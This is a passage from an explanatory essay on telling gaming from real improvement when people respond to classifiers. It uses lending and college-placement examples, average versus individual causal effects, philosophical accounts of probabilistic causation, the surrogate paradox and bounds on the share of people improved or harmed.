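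| Simulated data | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse (individualized) | Improvement-focused, individualized | Improvement-focused, subpopulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, every feature a cause | 41% | 49% | 95% | 94% |
| Abstract, one feature a symptom | 17% | 23% | 96% | 94% |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0% | 98% | 97% |
| Covid screening | 0% | 0% | 95% | 90% |

In the programming data, the older methods recommended that rejected job applicants touch up their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and none of the applicants ended up qualified. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or more experience. On the simulation's scale, following this advice took about eight times as much effort as following the counterfactual explanations and about a hundred times as much as following causal recourse.

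The subpopulation version did noticeably worse when the target was lower. With a target of 75% in the Covid data, 81% of people had a good outcome after individualized advice, compared with 61% after subpopulation advice. One reason is that only rejected people receive advice, but the subpopulation can include people the classifier had already accepted, so an average over both groups can overstate the chance of a good outcome for those who were rejected.

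The word "improvement" also has a weaker meaning here than in the counterfactual test. Both confidences measure the chance that a person has a good outcome after the action, so they include people who would have had one anyway. If the applicants in each mix of the running example had identical files, the confidence for opening the line would be 70% in both mixes, even though opening it improves 30% of applicants in the first and 15% in the second. Every run of the individualized procedure already includes an outcome before the action, so the procedure could easily measure improvement too. The share of runs that go from bad to good would give the chance that the action improves the person, and the share that go from good to bad would give the chance that it harms her.

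### What one record leaves out

All of this depends on inferring background factors from a person's record, and the factor that matters most may have left no trace there. Suppose a student's readiness for college is

Y = U₁ + U₂·C,

where C is 1 if she takes a remedial course and 0 if she doesn't. U₁ is her readiness without the course, and U₂ is what the course would add or take away. She hasn't taken it, and her readiness is 60. Since C is 0, the term with U₂ drops out, and U₁ must be 60. U₂ could be 10, 0 or −5, and her record would look exactly the same.

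The counterfactual test needs her U₂, the course's effect on her individually, which her record doesn't show. The best available guess is the average U₂ among similar students, unless students who start lower tend to gain more, in which case U₁ gives some information about U₂. Measuring her readiness only after the course doesn't solve the problem. If it is 68, she may have risen from 60 or fallen from 70.

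A record sometimes does reveal a background factor. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* describes a chain of three variables that could stand for a student's earlier grade, her readiness and a later test. Each step adds either 0 or 1, up to a maximum of 2. A student who starts at 0 and ends at 2 must have gained a point at both steps, so her readiness was 1, and it would have been 2 if she had started from 1. But the equation for readiness already assumes that an extra point at the start adds a point of readiness for everyone, so the record reveals only her own starting level, like U₁.

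In the Covid example, individualized confidence can depend heavily on the choice of equation. Under the original equation, vaccination harms the 9% of people whose U is 1. Under an alternative, 9% are free of Covid either way, 9% are infected either way, and the remaining 82% are free of it only if vaccinated. Infection rates with and without the vaccine are the same under both equations, and so is the link between infection and symptoms, so nobody could tell the equations apart using data on these three variables, however much they collected. But switching to the alternative lowers the individualized confidence of the unvaccinated visitor with symptoms from 99.5% to 90%, and raises that of an unvaccinated visitor without symptoms from 35% to 97%.

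Someone who holds the individual view can accept all this. A patient who took a pill and recovered either would or wouldn't have recovered without it, even if nobody will ever find out, and data can put limits on how many people an action improved. This reply depends on there being a definite fact about what would have happened. If repayment is partly chance, an applicant may have only a probability of repaying without the card. The test would then have to be a comparison of her probabilities with and without the card, which is still individual but even harder to check.

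### What the person knew or intended

Another objection is that the counterfactual test doesn't depend on what people were trying to do. Under this test, someone who takes a remedial course because she expects it to prepare her for college has, like the student who studied for months to no effect, gamed the placement rule if her score rises but her readiness doesn't.

Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as a deliberate change in behaviour that affects an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality it is meant to estimate. If a program estimates people's health from their food purchases and fitness trackers, someone who buys carrots he never eats and straps his tracker to his dog is gaming it, but someone who starts to exercise and eat well is not. Accidents and confusion don't count as gaming, but gaming doesn't require a malicious motive.

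Miller and colleagues call this distinction "qualitatively equivalent" to their own, even though their formulas don't mention purpose. The two distinctions agree within their model because everyone who changes their features does so to get a better decision. They differ on the sincere student. She gamed the rule if "without changing the quality" describes the result and she also wanted a higher score, but not if the phrase describes what she was trying to do. Bambauer and Zarsky add that a knowing attempt to change how the proxy is measured is enough to count as gaming. This fits the second reading better, since she made no such attempt.

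Intention alone wouldn't work as a definition of gaming either. Another student might enrol only to pick up test tricks and learn algebra anyway. He meant to game the test, but he is now ready for college, and a college would be wrong to reject him for his motive. Bambauer and Zarsky wouldn't call this gaming, because the quality itself changed. Their home buyers are a harder case, because Bambauer and Zarsky treat the whole group as gaming, yet a buyer who had never had to meet a monthly due date might well become a more reliable borrower through practice.

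Sociologists have looked at how people draw the line in practice. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarizes a 2019 study by Malte Ziewitz of British consultants who help websites rise in search results. It discusses the American retailer JC Penney, which got irrelevant pages to link to its site so that Google would rank it higher. After this came out in 2011, Google lowered the site's ranking. Many cases are less clear, and Kozlowska asks whether trading links might be acceptable when paying for them isn't, or whether a struggling small business deserves more leeway than a big retailer. According to *Shady Cultures*, search companies generally tolerate the consultants' work but penalize sites they think have gone too far.

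These questions are mostly about blame. A page full of irrelevant links is no more useful to readers when a small shop owns it, though the owner may have a better excuse. Likewise, the sincere student has done nothing wrong, but her placement score is still misleading, and she may struggle in the class it gets her into. A college should consider intention when deciding whom to punish, but it needs to know whether students are ready for a course before admitting them to it.

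Knowledge is a more promising criterion than intent, because it requires only that people act reasonably on the evidence they have. The student couldn't have known her own U₂ when she enrolled. At best she could have known how much the course had helped students like her on average.

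## The view that gaming is a property of a population's average response

A college can find out what a remedial course did for a thousand students on average, but not what it did for any one of them. So perhaps "gaming" and "improvement" should describe the average response of a group, not the response of one student. On this view, a placement rule causes improvement if students are better prepared on average after responding to it, and gaming if they aren't.

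Miller and colleagues define the terms in this way. For a classifier f and a population with true outcome Y, the improvement is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

This is their formula for people with features x, averaged over everybody's features. They say that f incentivizes improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. If a lender's rule leads all thousand applicants to open a credit line, I(f) is 0.15 in the first mix and zero in the second, so the same rule incentivizes improvement in the first mix and gaming in the second.

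The label "gaming" or "improvement" therefore applies to a classifier and a population together, not to opening a credit line or to any one applicant. Someone who would repay with or without the line is part of an improvement in the first mix and part of gaming in the second, even though the line has the same effect on her in both.

The word "otherwise" makes the second category too broad. If a lender approves only people over 40, applicants can't change their age in response, so I(f) is zero and the rule counts as incentivizing gaming under this definition. The formula also omits the proxy, so it can't distinguish a rule that people exploit from one they ignore. An easy fix is to say that a rule incentivizes gaming only if people's scores rise in response to it, which is closer to how Miller and colleagues describe gaming informally.

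### The case for judging by the average

A lender publishes one cutoff, and everyone who wants a loan responds to it. Before adopting it, the lender needs to know how it will affect repayment across all those people. An employer who pays a bonus for punctuality is in the same position, because he wants more work done. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that such bonuses don't raise productivity. An employer can act on that evidence without working out which of his staff gamed the bonus.

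The lender can also measure an average by introducing the new rule at half its branches, chosen at random, and comparing repayment there with repayment at the other branches, whose rule ignores credit cards. Every branch would have to lend to some applicants regardless of their scores, because otherwise the lender would not learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The difference in average repayment between the two groups of branches estimates I(f) without a causal graph or a theory of how applicants behave.

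Economists often evaluate policies this way. *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Heckman and Vytlacil, 2005) defines a "policy relevant treatment effect", which compares mean outcomes under two policies. It connects this effect with a welfare criterion, named after Jeremy Bentham, that judges policies by the total good they do. By that criterion, if each repaid loan counts equally, a rule that improves 300 people and harms 150 is as good as one that improves 150 and harms nobody.

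### Average improvement as a design goal

Miller and colleagues ask whether I(f) is positive. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, try to make it as large as possible. In their model a person's features x determine her true quality Q(x), but the designer sees only some of the features. The designer looks for the rule f with the highest

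E[Q(Δ(x, f))],

where Δ(x, f) is again the set of features a person moves to in response to f. They call this average welfare, and its rise above the starting average the gain. One of their examples is a car insurer that sets premiums partly from GPS records of how hard people accelerate and brake, and wants drivers to become safer.

In this model, quality is a weighted sum of the features. If each extra point of score earns the same reward, such as a fixed amount off the premium, the best rule drops the hidden features and keeps the weights of the visible ones in proportion. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the drivers, because an extra point is worth the same to all of them.

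With a pass mark, she does need to know about them. People respond only if they start close enough to the mark for passing to be worth the effort, and they stop once they reach it. The gain is then

(rise in quality per unit of movement) × (average distance moved),

where the average includes everyone who stays put.

A numerical example of theirs, restated here for a college, shows how much the second factor matters. Suppose readiness depends equally on persistence, writing and mathematics, and the college can't observe persistence. Applicants are equally persistent and write equally well, but their mathematics varies over a range 20 times as wide as the furthest any of them would move to pass. If the test weights writing and mathematics equally, only the few applicants near the pass mark respond to it. If it covers writing alone, with the mark set just within reach, every applicant works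 on their writing. The gain is then at least 20 times as large, even though the test ignores mathematics, which matters just as much as writing.

All the applicants then pass the writing test, so the college cannot use it to choose among them. That might not matter to a school authority, whose job is to educate everybody, but it would matter to a lender, whose profit depends on the people it accepts. Haghtalab and colleagues mention another possible goal, maximizing the average quality of the people accepted. But a very strict rule could score well on that measure by accepting a handful of excellent borrowers, without improving anyone. So the argument that institutions care about the average is stronger for public bodies than for banks.

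The model also can't show whether averages are a good guide when an action affects people differently, because people in it differ only in where they start. The same movement adds the same amount to everyone's quality, so if the average gain is positive, everyone who moved has improved, and the population and individual views agree. Miller and colleagues describe a fixed function from features to quality as the strongest possible causal model. Their framework also allows weaker models, in which the two views can conflict.

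### A cause with no average effect

An example from Miller and colleagues pulls them apart completely. The true outcome is

Y = εX,

where ε varies from person to person, is independent of X, and averages zero. Let ε be 1 for half the population and −1 for the other half. X could be the credit a person has, in thousands of dollars, and Y how far ahead or behind she is a year later compared with having had no credit. With $2,000 of credit, those who use it well end up $2,000 ahead, and those who use it badly end up $2,000 behind. If everyone gets another $1,000, the first group is $3,000 ahead and the second $3,000 behind.

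Half the people have gained $1,000 and half have lost $1,000. The average is still zero, as it would be at any level of credit. I(f) is therefore zero for every classifier that gets people to change X, so all such classifiers incentivize gaming.

That description is odd. X causes Y, so raising X is improvement under the causal-feature rule. Judged person by person, it is improvement for half the population and harm for the rest. The description also doesn't fit Miller and colleagues' informal account, in which gaming changes the prediction but not the true outcome, because here everyone's true outcome changed.

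Miller and colleagues use the example for a different purpose, to show where one of their theorems stops applying. The theorem is, roughly, that anyone who can reliably design classifiers that cause improvement can also work out which way the arrows in a causal graph point. Suppose a researcher knows that credit and savings are directly linked, but not which affects the other. She has a program that, for any population and any costs of acting, either finds a classifier with positive I(f) or correctly reports that none exists. She can use it to work out the direction as follows.

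1. She makes savings the true outcome.
2. She sets the costs so that people can change their credit for free, while changing anything else costs more than any reward could be worth.
3. She runs the program. If it finds a classifier, credit must affect savings. If it reports that there is none, she concludes that savings affect credit.

Repeating this for every link gives the direction of each one. Data alone often can't determine those directions, so designing good incentives must involve some causal knowledge.

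Her conclusion from a failure depends on the paper's Assumption 4.1. Wherever one variable affects another, some way of setting the first, based on the other variables in the graph, must raise the average of the second. No such way exists when Y = εX, because X carries no information about ε. The program would correctly report failure, and the researcher would draw the arrow backwards.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover graphs with links like this one, although Miller and colleagues say it is easy to adapt if the assumption holds for only some links. They prove that the assumption holds, given faithfulness, in additive noise models, where each variable is a function of its causes plus a separate noise term. In those models, the same change has the same effect on people who match on all the other causes, so the models leave out the hidden differences in effect that make the word "gaming"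 hard to apply.

Perfect cancellation is presumably rare, and a slight imbalance is enough to satisfy the assumption. If ε were 1 for 505 people in a thousand and −1 for the other 495, raising X would raise the average of Y a little, and the theorem would apply to this link again. That sensitivity suits a theorem about the direction of arrows, but it would also switch the verdict on the classifier from gaming to improvement because five people moved from one group to the other. The size of I(f) is much more informative here than its sign.

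### Who opens the credit line

So far we have assumed that everybody responds to the classifier. In practice some people won't, and I(f) depends on which ones. In the second mix, for example, the line would improve 150 people and harm 150, and 70% repay without it.

| Who opens the line | Repayment rate | I(f) | Average effect on those who open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone except the harmed type | 85% | +15 points | +17.6 points |
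| Only the improved type | 85% | +15 points | +100 points |
| Everyone except the improved type | 55% | −15 points | −17.6 points |

If everyone the line would improve opens it and no one it would harm does, 850 people repay. In the reverse case, only 550 do. The line's population average effect is zero in every row because it is the average over all thousand applicants if they all opened the line. Even with that average at zero, the classifier could be anything from clearly good to clearly bad.

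The last column is what statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated, the average effect among people who actually take the action. People who don't open the line are unaffected by it, so

I(f) = (share who open the line) × (average effect on those who open it).

Miller and colleagues also compare improvement to this quantity, but their treatment is exposure to the classifier, which everyone in their model receives. If the treatment is the credit line, only people who open one are treated.

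If the lender gave cards to randomly chosen applicants from the second mix, it would correctly estimate an average effect of zero. It could easily conclude that rewarding new cards would be harmless. But repayment would then fall to 55%, because the people who opened cards would be those whom a new card makes less likely to repay. Randomizing the *rule* across branches avoids this mistake, because applicants at each branch then decide for themselves whether to open a card.

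Whether a response counts as gaming can also depend on the size of the lender's reward. Suppose a small bonus for opening a line attracts only the 150 people who would improve by opening one, and a larger bonus attracts everyone. I(f) is 15 points under the small bonus and zero under the large one. The 150 do the same thing with the same result in both cases, but they are part of an improvement under the small bonus and part of gaming under the large one, because the other 850 people also open lines.

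I(f) compares repayment with its level before anyone responded, so it alone doesn't show how bad the larger bonus is. A lender that already offers the small bonus should compare the two policies directly, as Heckman and Vytlacil do. Repayment falls from 85% to 70% and 850 more people open the line, a loss of about 18 points for each additional person.

### Do the people who would gain act?

In the best-response model that Miller and colleagues use, a person's action depends only on her recorded features, so applicants with identical files all act the same way. The model therefore cannot represent a case where, among people with the same file, those who open the credit line are the ones it would help.

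Economists have studied this possibility for decades, usually with what they call the Roy model. In the version that Heckman and Vytlacil use, a person takes an action if

Y(1) − Y(0) − C ≥ 0,

where C is the cost to her and the outcome is something she values, such as her future earnings. People with larger gains are then more likely to act, unless their costs are also higher. Heckman and Vytlacil call the difference between the effect on the treated and the population average effect a "sorting gain". In the second row of the table it is 17.6 points. The two effects are equal if everyone has the same effect, or if people don't act on the differences, perhaps because they can't predict them.

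College attendance seems to fit this pattern. Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil (2010), in *Estimating Marginal Returns to Education*, studied the wages of 1,747 white American men, about half of whom had been to college. To separate the effect of college from differences between the men, they used circumstances that made attendance easier or harder, such as local tuition and whether the county had a college. In one version of their model, each year of college raised wages by 28.8% for the men most inclined to go, and would have lowered them by 15.6% for the least inclined. Those extremes depend on a strong assumption about the shape of the distributions. A more flexible test also found that men with larger gains were more likely to attend, though only at the 10% significance level.

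The gap between average and marginal students was large. A conventional estimate of the return from the same data is 9.5% per year of college. But Carneiro and colleagues estimate a return of only 1.5% for the extra students who would attend under a policy that slightly raised everyone's chance of attending by the same proportion. A college that saw good results from its current applicants could be badly wrong about the results of encouraging more people to apply.

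The people who would gain most from an action can also be the least likely to take it. Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who Benefits from Universal Child Care?*, studied a German reform that entitled every child to a subsidized half-day place from the age of three. In the region they examined, the share of children attending for at least three years rose from 41% to 67%. Children who were less likely to attend gained more in school readiness, which doctors there test in all children before they start school. The estimated effect was negative for those who attended early and strongly positive for those who didn't.

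Cornelissen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because parents made the decision for their children. Well-educated parents may have chosen child care for the sake of their own careers, even though their children would have done well at home. When there weren't enough places, centres also favoured mothers with jobs. Children from disadvantaged families, who had more to gain, were then less likely to get in.

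Neither study involves people responding to a classifier, and it isn't obvious which study's subjects a lender's applicants would resemble. Like the men choosing college, an applicant decides for herself and lives with the consequences, including a default. But like the parents, she may be choosing for a reason other than the measured outcome, because she wants the card in order to get approved for the loan. The applicants who most want approval may already be short of money, and a second card could either rescue them or push them into default. To find out which happens more often, the lender would have to measure repayment among the people who respond to its own rule, and measure it again whenever a change to the rule leads new people to respond.

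## What an average effect can hide

In the first mix, opening the credit line counts as improvement because it raises repayment by 15 points on average, even though it pushes 150 people into default. An average is only one way to sum up a thousand individual effects, so anyone who takes the population view needs a reason for choosing the average. Philosophers had much the same argument in the 1970s and 1980s about whether a sentence such as "smoking causes lung cancer" can be true if smoking protects a few people.

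### Raising the chances in every situation

We can't tell whether C causes E just by checking whether E is more probable when C is present, as Cartwright (1979) explains in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*. Suppose smoking causes heart disease, but many smokers also exercise, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking damages it. Smokers could then have less heart disease than non-smokers overall, even though they have more of it both among people who exercise and among people who don't. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

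Cartwright's solution is to hold fixed everything else that affects E, apart from the steps by which C itself produces it. Each combination of these other factors is a background context. C causes E only if it raises the probability of E in all of them:

P(E given C and K) > P(E given K) for every context K.

This requirement is called contextual unanimity. Cartwright makes an exception for contexts in which E is certain with or without C, because nothing could make E more probable.

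If the contexts in the running example include everything that affects repayment, an applicant's context determines her response type. Cartwright's exception covers the 400 people in the first mix who repay either way. It doesn't cover the 150 who default either way, so they would prevent the line from counting as a cause of repayment even if it harmed nobody. In 1980 Brian Skyrms proposed a weaker condition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in at least one context and lower it in none. Under this condition, the line could count as a cause despite the people who default either way, but not despite the 150 it harms.

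Cartwright deals with exceptions by adding conditions to the cause. Swallowing acid can kill, and so can swallowing alkali, but swallowing both may do no harm. She concludes that acid *without alkali* causes death. Likewise, "opening a credit line while in steady work" might cause repayment even if "opening a credit line" doesn't. This is the same as describing the action more finely, and it has the same drawback.

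Cartwright gives a different criterion for deciding what to do. People who don't know which context they are in should weight each context by its probability, then compare their average chance of reaching their goal with and without the action. By that criterion, getting everyone in the first mix to open a line is an effective strategy for raising repayment, even though opening a line doesn't *cause* repayment under the unanimity requirement. A lender choosing a rule is choosing a strategy, so this criterion is a reason for it to use the average.

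### Averaging over a fair sample

Dupré rejected unanimity altogether in 1984 and restates his case in *Probabilistic Causality* (1990). Suppose smoking makes lung cancer 12 times as likely on average but lowers the risk for a few people with an unusual constitution. Under unanimity, smoking then doesn't cause lung cancer. Since nobody can rule out that such people exist, the tobacco industry's defenders would be right that nobody knows smoking causes lung cancer.

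He proposes judging a cause by its average effect in a fair sample, meaning one with the same mix of relevant characteristics as the whole population. In symbols, C causes E if

Σ P(E given C and B) × P(B) > Σ P(E given not-C and B) × P(B),

where each sum runs over all the background contexts B. If C is opening the line and E is repayment, the left side minus the right is the population average effect. Randomized trials estimate this difference, because random assignment gives both groups roughly the same mix of contexts.

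Unanimity is also practically impossible to check. With n yes-or-no factors there are 2ⁿ contexts, so 31 factors give about two billion. Dupré points out that this is comparable to the number of people in the world, which would leave about one person in each context. With a thousand applicants, ten factors would be enough to leave about one in each. He also finds it arbitrary to let a cause's strength vary without limit between contexts but forbid its direction from changing.

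Eells (1991), in a book also called *Probabilistic Causality*, defends unanimity by tying each causal claim to a population. A factor is positive for an outcome if it raises the outcome's probability in every context found in that population, negative if it lowers it in every context, neutral if it never changes it, and mixed otherwise. In Dupré's example, smoking is mixed for the whole population, but positive for most people and negative for the unusual few. Dupré had already objected that, on this approach, nobody would know which population a claim was about until they had found every relevant factor.

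Eells had earlier called average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique*, his book offers the difference between Dupré's two sums as a measure of a cause's average significance.

The lender could use both Eells's classification and the average effect. Eells would call the line mixed in both of our mixes, although it adds 150 repaid loans in the first and none in the second. The average effect shows that difference, but it is zero both for the line in the second mix and for piggybacking, which doesn't change anyone's repayment.

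Eells also separates general claims from claims about single cases. Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, mentions a well-known example in which a squirrel kicks a golf ball. The kick makes the ball less likely to go into the hole, but the ball goes in because of it. Similarly, a credit line might be more likely to hurt than help people in an applicant's position and still be what got her through a difficult month. For single cases, Eells considers only the context that actually occurred, so on his account neither unanimity nor a good average settles what the credit line did for her.

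The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute between Dupré and Eells as one about how to use the word "cause", since they agree about which factors matter. Weinberger argues that the earlier philosophers mixed up two problems. One is confounding, as when smokers happen to exercise, which distorts a measurement and has to be removed. The other is that effects differ between people, which isn't a distortion. Suppose exercise lowers the risk of heart disease by 20 percentage points for the quarter of people with a family history of the disease, and by 10 points for everyone else. The average reduction is 12.5 points, and an unconfounded study can measure it correctly without recording anyone's family history.

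This is a good reason to stop arguing about the word "cause", but it doesn't help the lender decide whether to reward new credit lines. A new line affects repayment in both mixes. The lender still has to decide how much weight to give the people whom the line harms, and that weight differs greatly between the philosophers' criteria.

### Three tests for an action

We can turn the dispute into three tests for whether an action improves a population. The first, based on Dupré's criterion, requires the average effect to be positive. The second, based on Skyrms's, requires the action to help some group and harm none. The third requires the action to improve some minimum share of people. This is close to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's formula, in which a cause must raise the probability of its effect across a "sufficient range" of contexts.

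The table shows the results of these tests for both mixes and for an invented budgeting class that improves 50 people in a thousand and harms nobody. The minimum share is 25%, and for now each response type counts as a group.

| Test | Credit line, first mix | Credit line, second mix | Budgeting class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive average effect | Passes (+15 points) | Fails (0) | Passes (+5 points) |
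| No group harmed | Fails (150 harmed) | Fails (150 harmed) | Passes |
| At least 25% improved | Passes (30%) | Fails (15%) | Fails (5%) |

The average test lets gains offset harms. That may suit a lender whose loans are all the same size, but a default can harm a borrower much more than a repaid loan helps her. If each harm counted twice as much as each gain, the first mix would only break even. Using the plain average therefore involves a judgement about how to weigh people against each other.

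The no-harm test protects the 150, but hardly any real action would pass it if the groups were small enough. If even one applicant ran up a ruinous balance, the credit line would fail the test, however many others it helped. A lender that applied the test strictly would reward almost no actions and would exclude many that help people a great deal.

In practice the lender can compare only the groups it records, and the result depends on which groups those are. Suppose it splits the thousand applicants in the first mix by how steady their wages are.

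| Group | Applicants | Improved | Harmed | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady wages | 500 | 250 | 50 | +40 points |
| Steady wages | 500 | 50 | 100 | −10 points |

The line fails the test because, on average, it harms people with steady wages. If the lender split the same applicants by birth month instead, each group would probably show an effect of around 15 points, and the line would pass even though it would still harm 150 people. Cartwright would object to dividing them by birth month because only factors that affect the outcome should define the contexts. But the lender may not know what those factors are, or may not record them.

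The minimum-share test needs a threshold, and the data don't provide one. At 10% the line would pass in both mixes, and at 35% it would fail in both. The result also depends on which group the share is measured against. In the second mix the line improves only 15% of all applicants, but most of the others would have repaid anyway, and it prevents half of the 300 defaults that would otherwise occur. In the first mix it prevents 300 of 450, or two-thirds.

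This test also doesn't count harm unless the lender sets a limit on it. If an action improved 400 of 1,000 people and harmed 450, it would pass a 25% threshold even though repayment would fall by five points. An experiment that measures only the average effect doesn't show what share of people improved.

The average is the easiest of these quantities to measure, and a lender can reasonably start there. But a positive average doesn't justify calling the line an improvement without also mentioning the people it harms.

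### When each step works on average

Averages can also mislead a designer who reasons in steps. Suppose a college wants better-prepared applicants and is considering rewarding hours of study. One experiment shows that joining a homework club makes students study longer. Another shows that studying longer raises readiness for college. The college concludes that the club must raise readiness too.

The conclusion could be wrong even if both experiments are right. Suppose half the students have evening jobs and study very little. The club adds three hours a week to their studying, but they lose that much sleep, and each added hour lowers their readiness by one point. The other students are well rested. The club adds only one hour a week to their studying, and that hour raises their readiness by two points.

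| Students | Extra study hours from the club | Change in readiness per extra hour | Change in readiness from the club |
|---|---|---|---|
| With evening jobs | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Without evening jobs | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| **Average** | **+2** | **+0.5** | **−0.5** |

On average, the club raises study hours by two and each hour raises readiness by half a point. Multiplying these averages suggests a gain of one point, but readiness actually falls by half a point. The correct formula, if the club affects readiness only through study hours, is

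average effect of the action = (average rise in the feature) × (average effect of each unit) + covariance.

The covariance measures whether the people whose feature rises most also gain most from each unit. Here it is −1.5, because the club adds the most hours for the students who are hurt by them. The average effect is therefore 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, because a treatment can improve a surrogate endpoint and still harm patients. Chen, Geng and Jia described it in 2007, and in 2013 VanderWeele worked out further conditions that rule it out. In this simple case, it can't happen if extra hours never hurt anyone and the club never reduces anyone's hours. It also can't happen if the number of hours the club adds is unrelated to how much a student gains from each hour.

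Either condition may fail when people respond to a classifier. If a lender rewarded higher credit limits, the people who raised their limits most might well be those most likely to spend up to them. Rewarding higher limits might then fail to help them, even if higher limits help borrowers on average. So the paradox is a problem for the causal-feature rule even when the feature improves the true outcome on average.

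Reasoning in steps can fail even under stricter criteria. Cartwright notes that A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C, even under her unanimity requirement. The college would do better to measure readiness directly, comparing students who were offered the club with those who weren't.

### Taking a verdict to another population

Eells objected to the average because its sign can depend on who is in the population. If smoking protected the hearts of people who exercise and damaged everyone else's, whether it "caused" heart attacks would depend on how many people exercised. Dupré accepts this because smoking might also have been good for the heart if our biochemistry had been different, and he sees no reason why our habits shouldn't affect what smoking does to us too.

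This dependence matters to the lender. Suppose it finds that the credit line raises repayment by 15 points in a city where half the applicants have unsteady wages, with the effects on the two wage groups shown in the table above. It then introduces the same rule in other towns, where the line has the same average effect on each wage group as in the city.

| Share with unsteady wages | Calculation | Average effect |
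|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 | +15 points |
| 20% | 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 10 | −5 points |

The rule causes improvement in the city, has no average effect in one town, and lowers repayment in another. The original study was sound, but it gave reliable evidence only about the population it sampled, as Dupré says of experiments generally.

If the lender knows the effect on each wage group, it can redo this calculation for any town before it introduces the rule. But that assumes people with unsteady wages respond the same way everywhere. In a town where most of them already have several cards, one more might bring them more debt and little extra security. The calculation would be reliable only if their files included the other cards and anything else that changes the effect.

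Comparing ordinary repayment rates wouldn't reveal the problem either. In the first mix, 55% of applicants repay without the line. Another population could have the same rate but consist of 150 people whom the line improves, 300 whom it harms, 250 who repay either way and 300 who default either way. If everyone in that population opened the line, repayment would fall from 55% to 40%.

An advantage of unanimity is that if an action harms nobody in any context, its average effect can't be negative, however many people are in each context. A lender could take the budgeting class to a town with a completely different mix of applicants, and at worst the class would make no difference to repayment. Cartwright similarly shows that anything that meets her criterion for a cause is an effective strategy in every situation.

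This guarantee covers only the contexts someone has considered. A new town may include people unlike anyone in the original population, such as workers who would lose a shift by going to the class and then miss a payment.

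## Whether anyone can know who improved

A lender that judges each applicant separately needs to know whether the credit line changed her repayment. A lender that only wants to limit harm still needs to know how many people its rule harms. Neither lender's records show this directly, because they contain only one of each person's two potential outcomes. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In one of his examples, a fourth-grade child spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Her test score shows how she did under that programme, but nobody can observe the score she would have got that year under the standard one.

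### What one person's record can settle

People sometimes seem to get around this problem. If Holland flicks a switch and the light comes on, he feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. He assumes that the room behaves the same way each time and that earlier flicks don't affect later ones. He can't prove either assumption, but both are plausible for a light. They are much less plausible for a credit line. A lender could compare an applicant's year without the line to her next year with it, but her wages may have changed in between. Giving her the line first wouldn't help, because she would carry her debts into the year without it. Similarly, a student who has taken a remedial course can't undo its effects to see how she would have done without it.

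Even when researchers can repeat a treatment, a person's results may be a poor guide to her own response. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, describe a trial by Shumaker and Metzler that compared two versions of a drug by giving each volunteer both versions twice. The trial found no evidence that the difference between the versions varied from person to person. The average across all volunteers was a better estimate of that difference for each volunteer than her own measurements were.

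If an applicant opens the line and defaults, the line can't have improved her. A lender that lent to everyone in the first mix would know this about the 300 people who defaulted, though it couldn't tell the 150 whom the line harmed from the 150 who would have defaulted anyway. The 700 who repaid are harder to judge, because they all opened a line and repaid a loan, but the line improved 300 of them and made no difference to the other 400.

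### Limits on how many improved

An experiment can put bounds on the number of people in each response type. Suppose the lender takes a large group of applicants like those in the first mix, opens credit lines for a random half, and lends to everybody. It finds that p₁ = 70% of those with a credit line repay, compared with p₀ = 55% of those without one.

Everyone whom the line improves repays with it, so they can't be more than 70% of applicants. They would also default without it, so they can't be more than 45%. For the lower limit, recall that the difference between the two repayment rates is the improved share minus the harmed share. The harmed share can't be negative, so the improved share is at least 15%. In general,

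max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share improved ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

Tian and Pearl (2000) derive these bounds in *Probabilities of Causation* and show that this kind of experiment can't narrow them without further assumptions. Subtracting the average effect from each bound gives the range for the share harmed.

| | First mix | Second mix |
|---|---|---|
| Repay with the line | 70% | 70% |
| Repay without the line | 55% | 70% |
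| Share improved, possible range | 15% to 45% | 0% to 30% |
| Share improved, true value | 30% | 15% |
| Share harmed, possible range | 0% to 30% | 0% to 30% |
| Share harmed, true value | 15% | 15% |

In the second mix, a line that never affected anyone's repayment would give the lender the same results as one that improved three in ten applicants and harmed another three in ten. Enrolling a million applicants wouldn't narrow the ranges, because they don't come from sampling error. The lender couldn't tell in either mix whether the line improves at least 25% of applicants, the threshold in the minimum-share test.

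The same reasoning limits what the lender can conclude about one applicant who opened the line and repaid. Tian and Pearl use the term "probability of necessity" for the chance that she would have defaulted if she had not opened the line. In the first mix, a lender who knows nothing else about her can only place this chance between 15/70 (21%) and 45/70 (64%). The true figure is 300/700 (43%).

Courts face a similar question when someone blames an illness on a drug or a chemical. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required that the exposure at least double the risk, because the exposure then causes more than half of the illnesses among exposed people. The credit line multiplies the repayment rate by only 1.27, so when an applicant repays, the lender can't say whether they more likely improved or would have repaid anyway.

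### Assuming that nobody is harmed

If the lender assumes that the line never harms anyone, the range for the improved share shrinks to a single number, the average effect. In the first mix that is 15%, but the true share is 30%, so the lender would miss half of the people who improved and all 150 who were harmed. In the second mix, the lender would conclude that nobody improved, when 150 people did.

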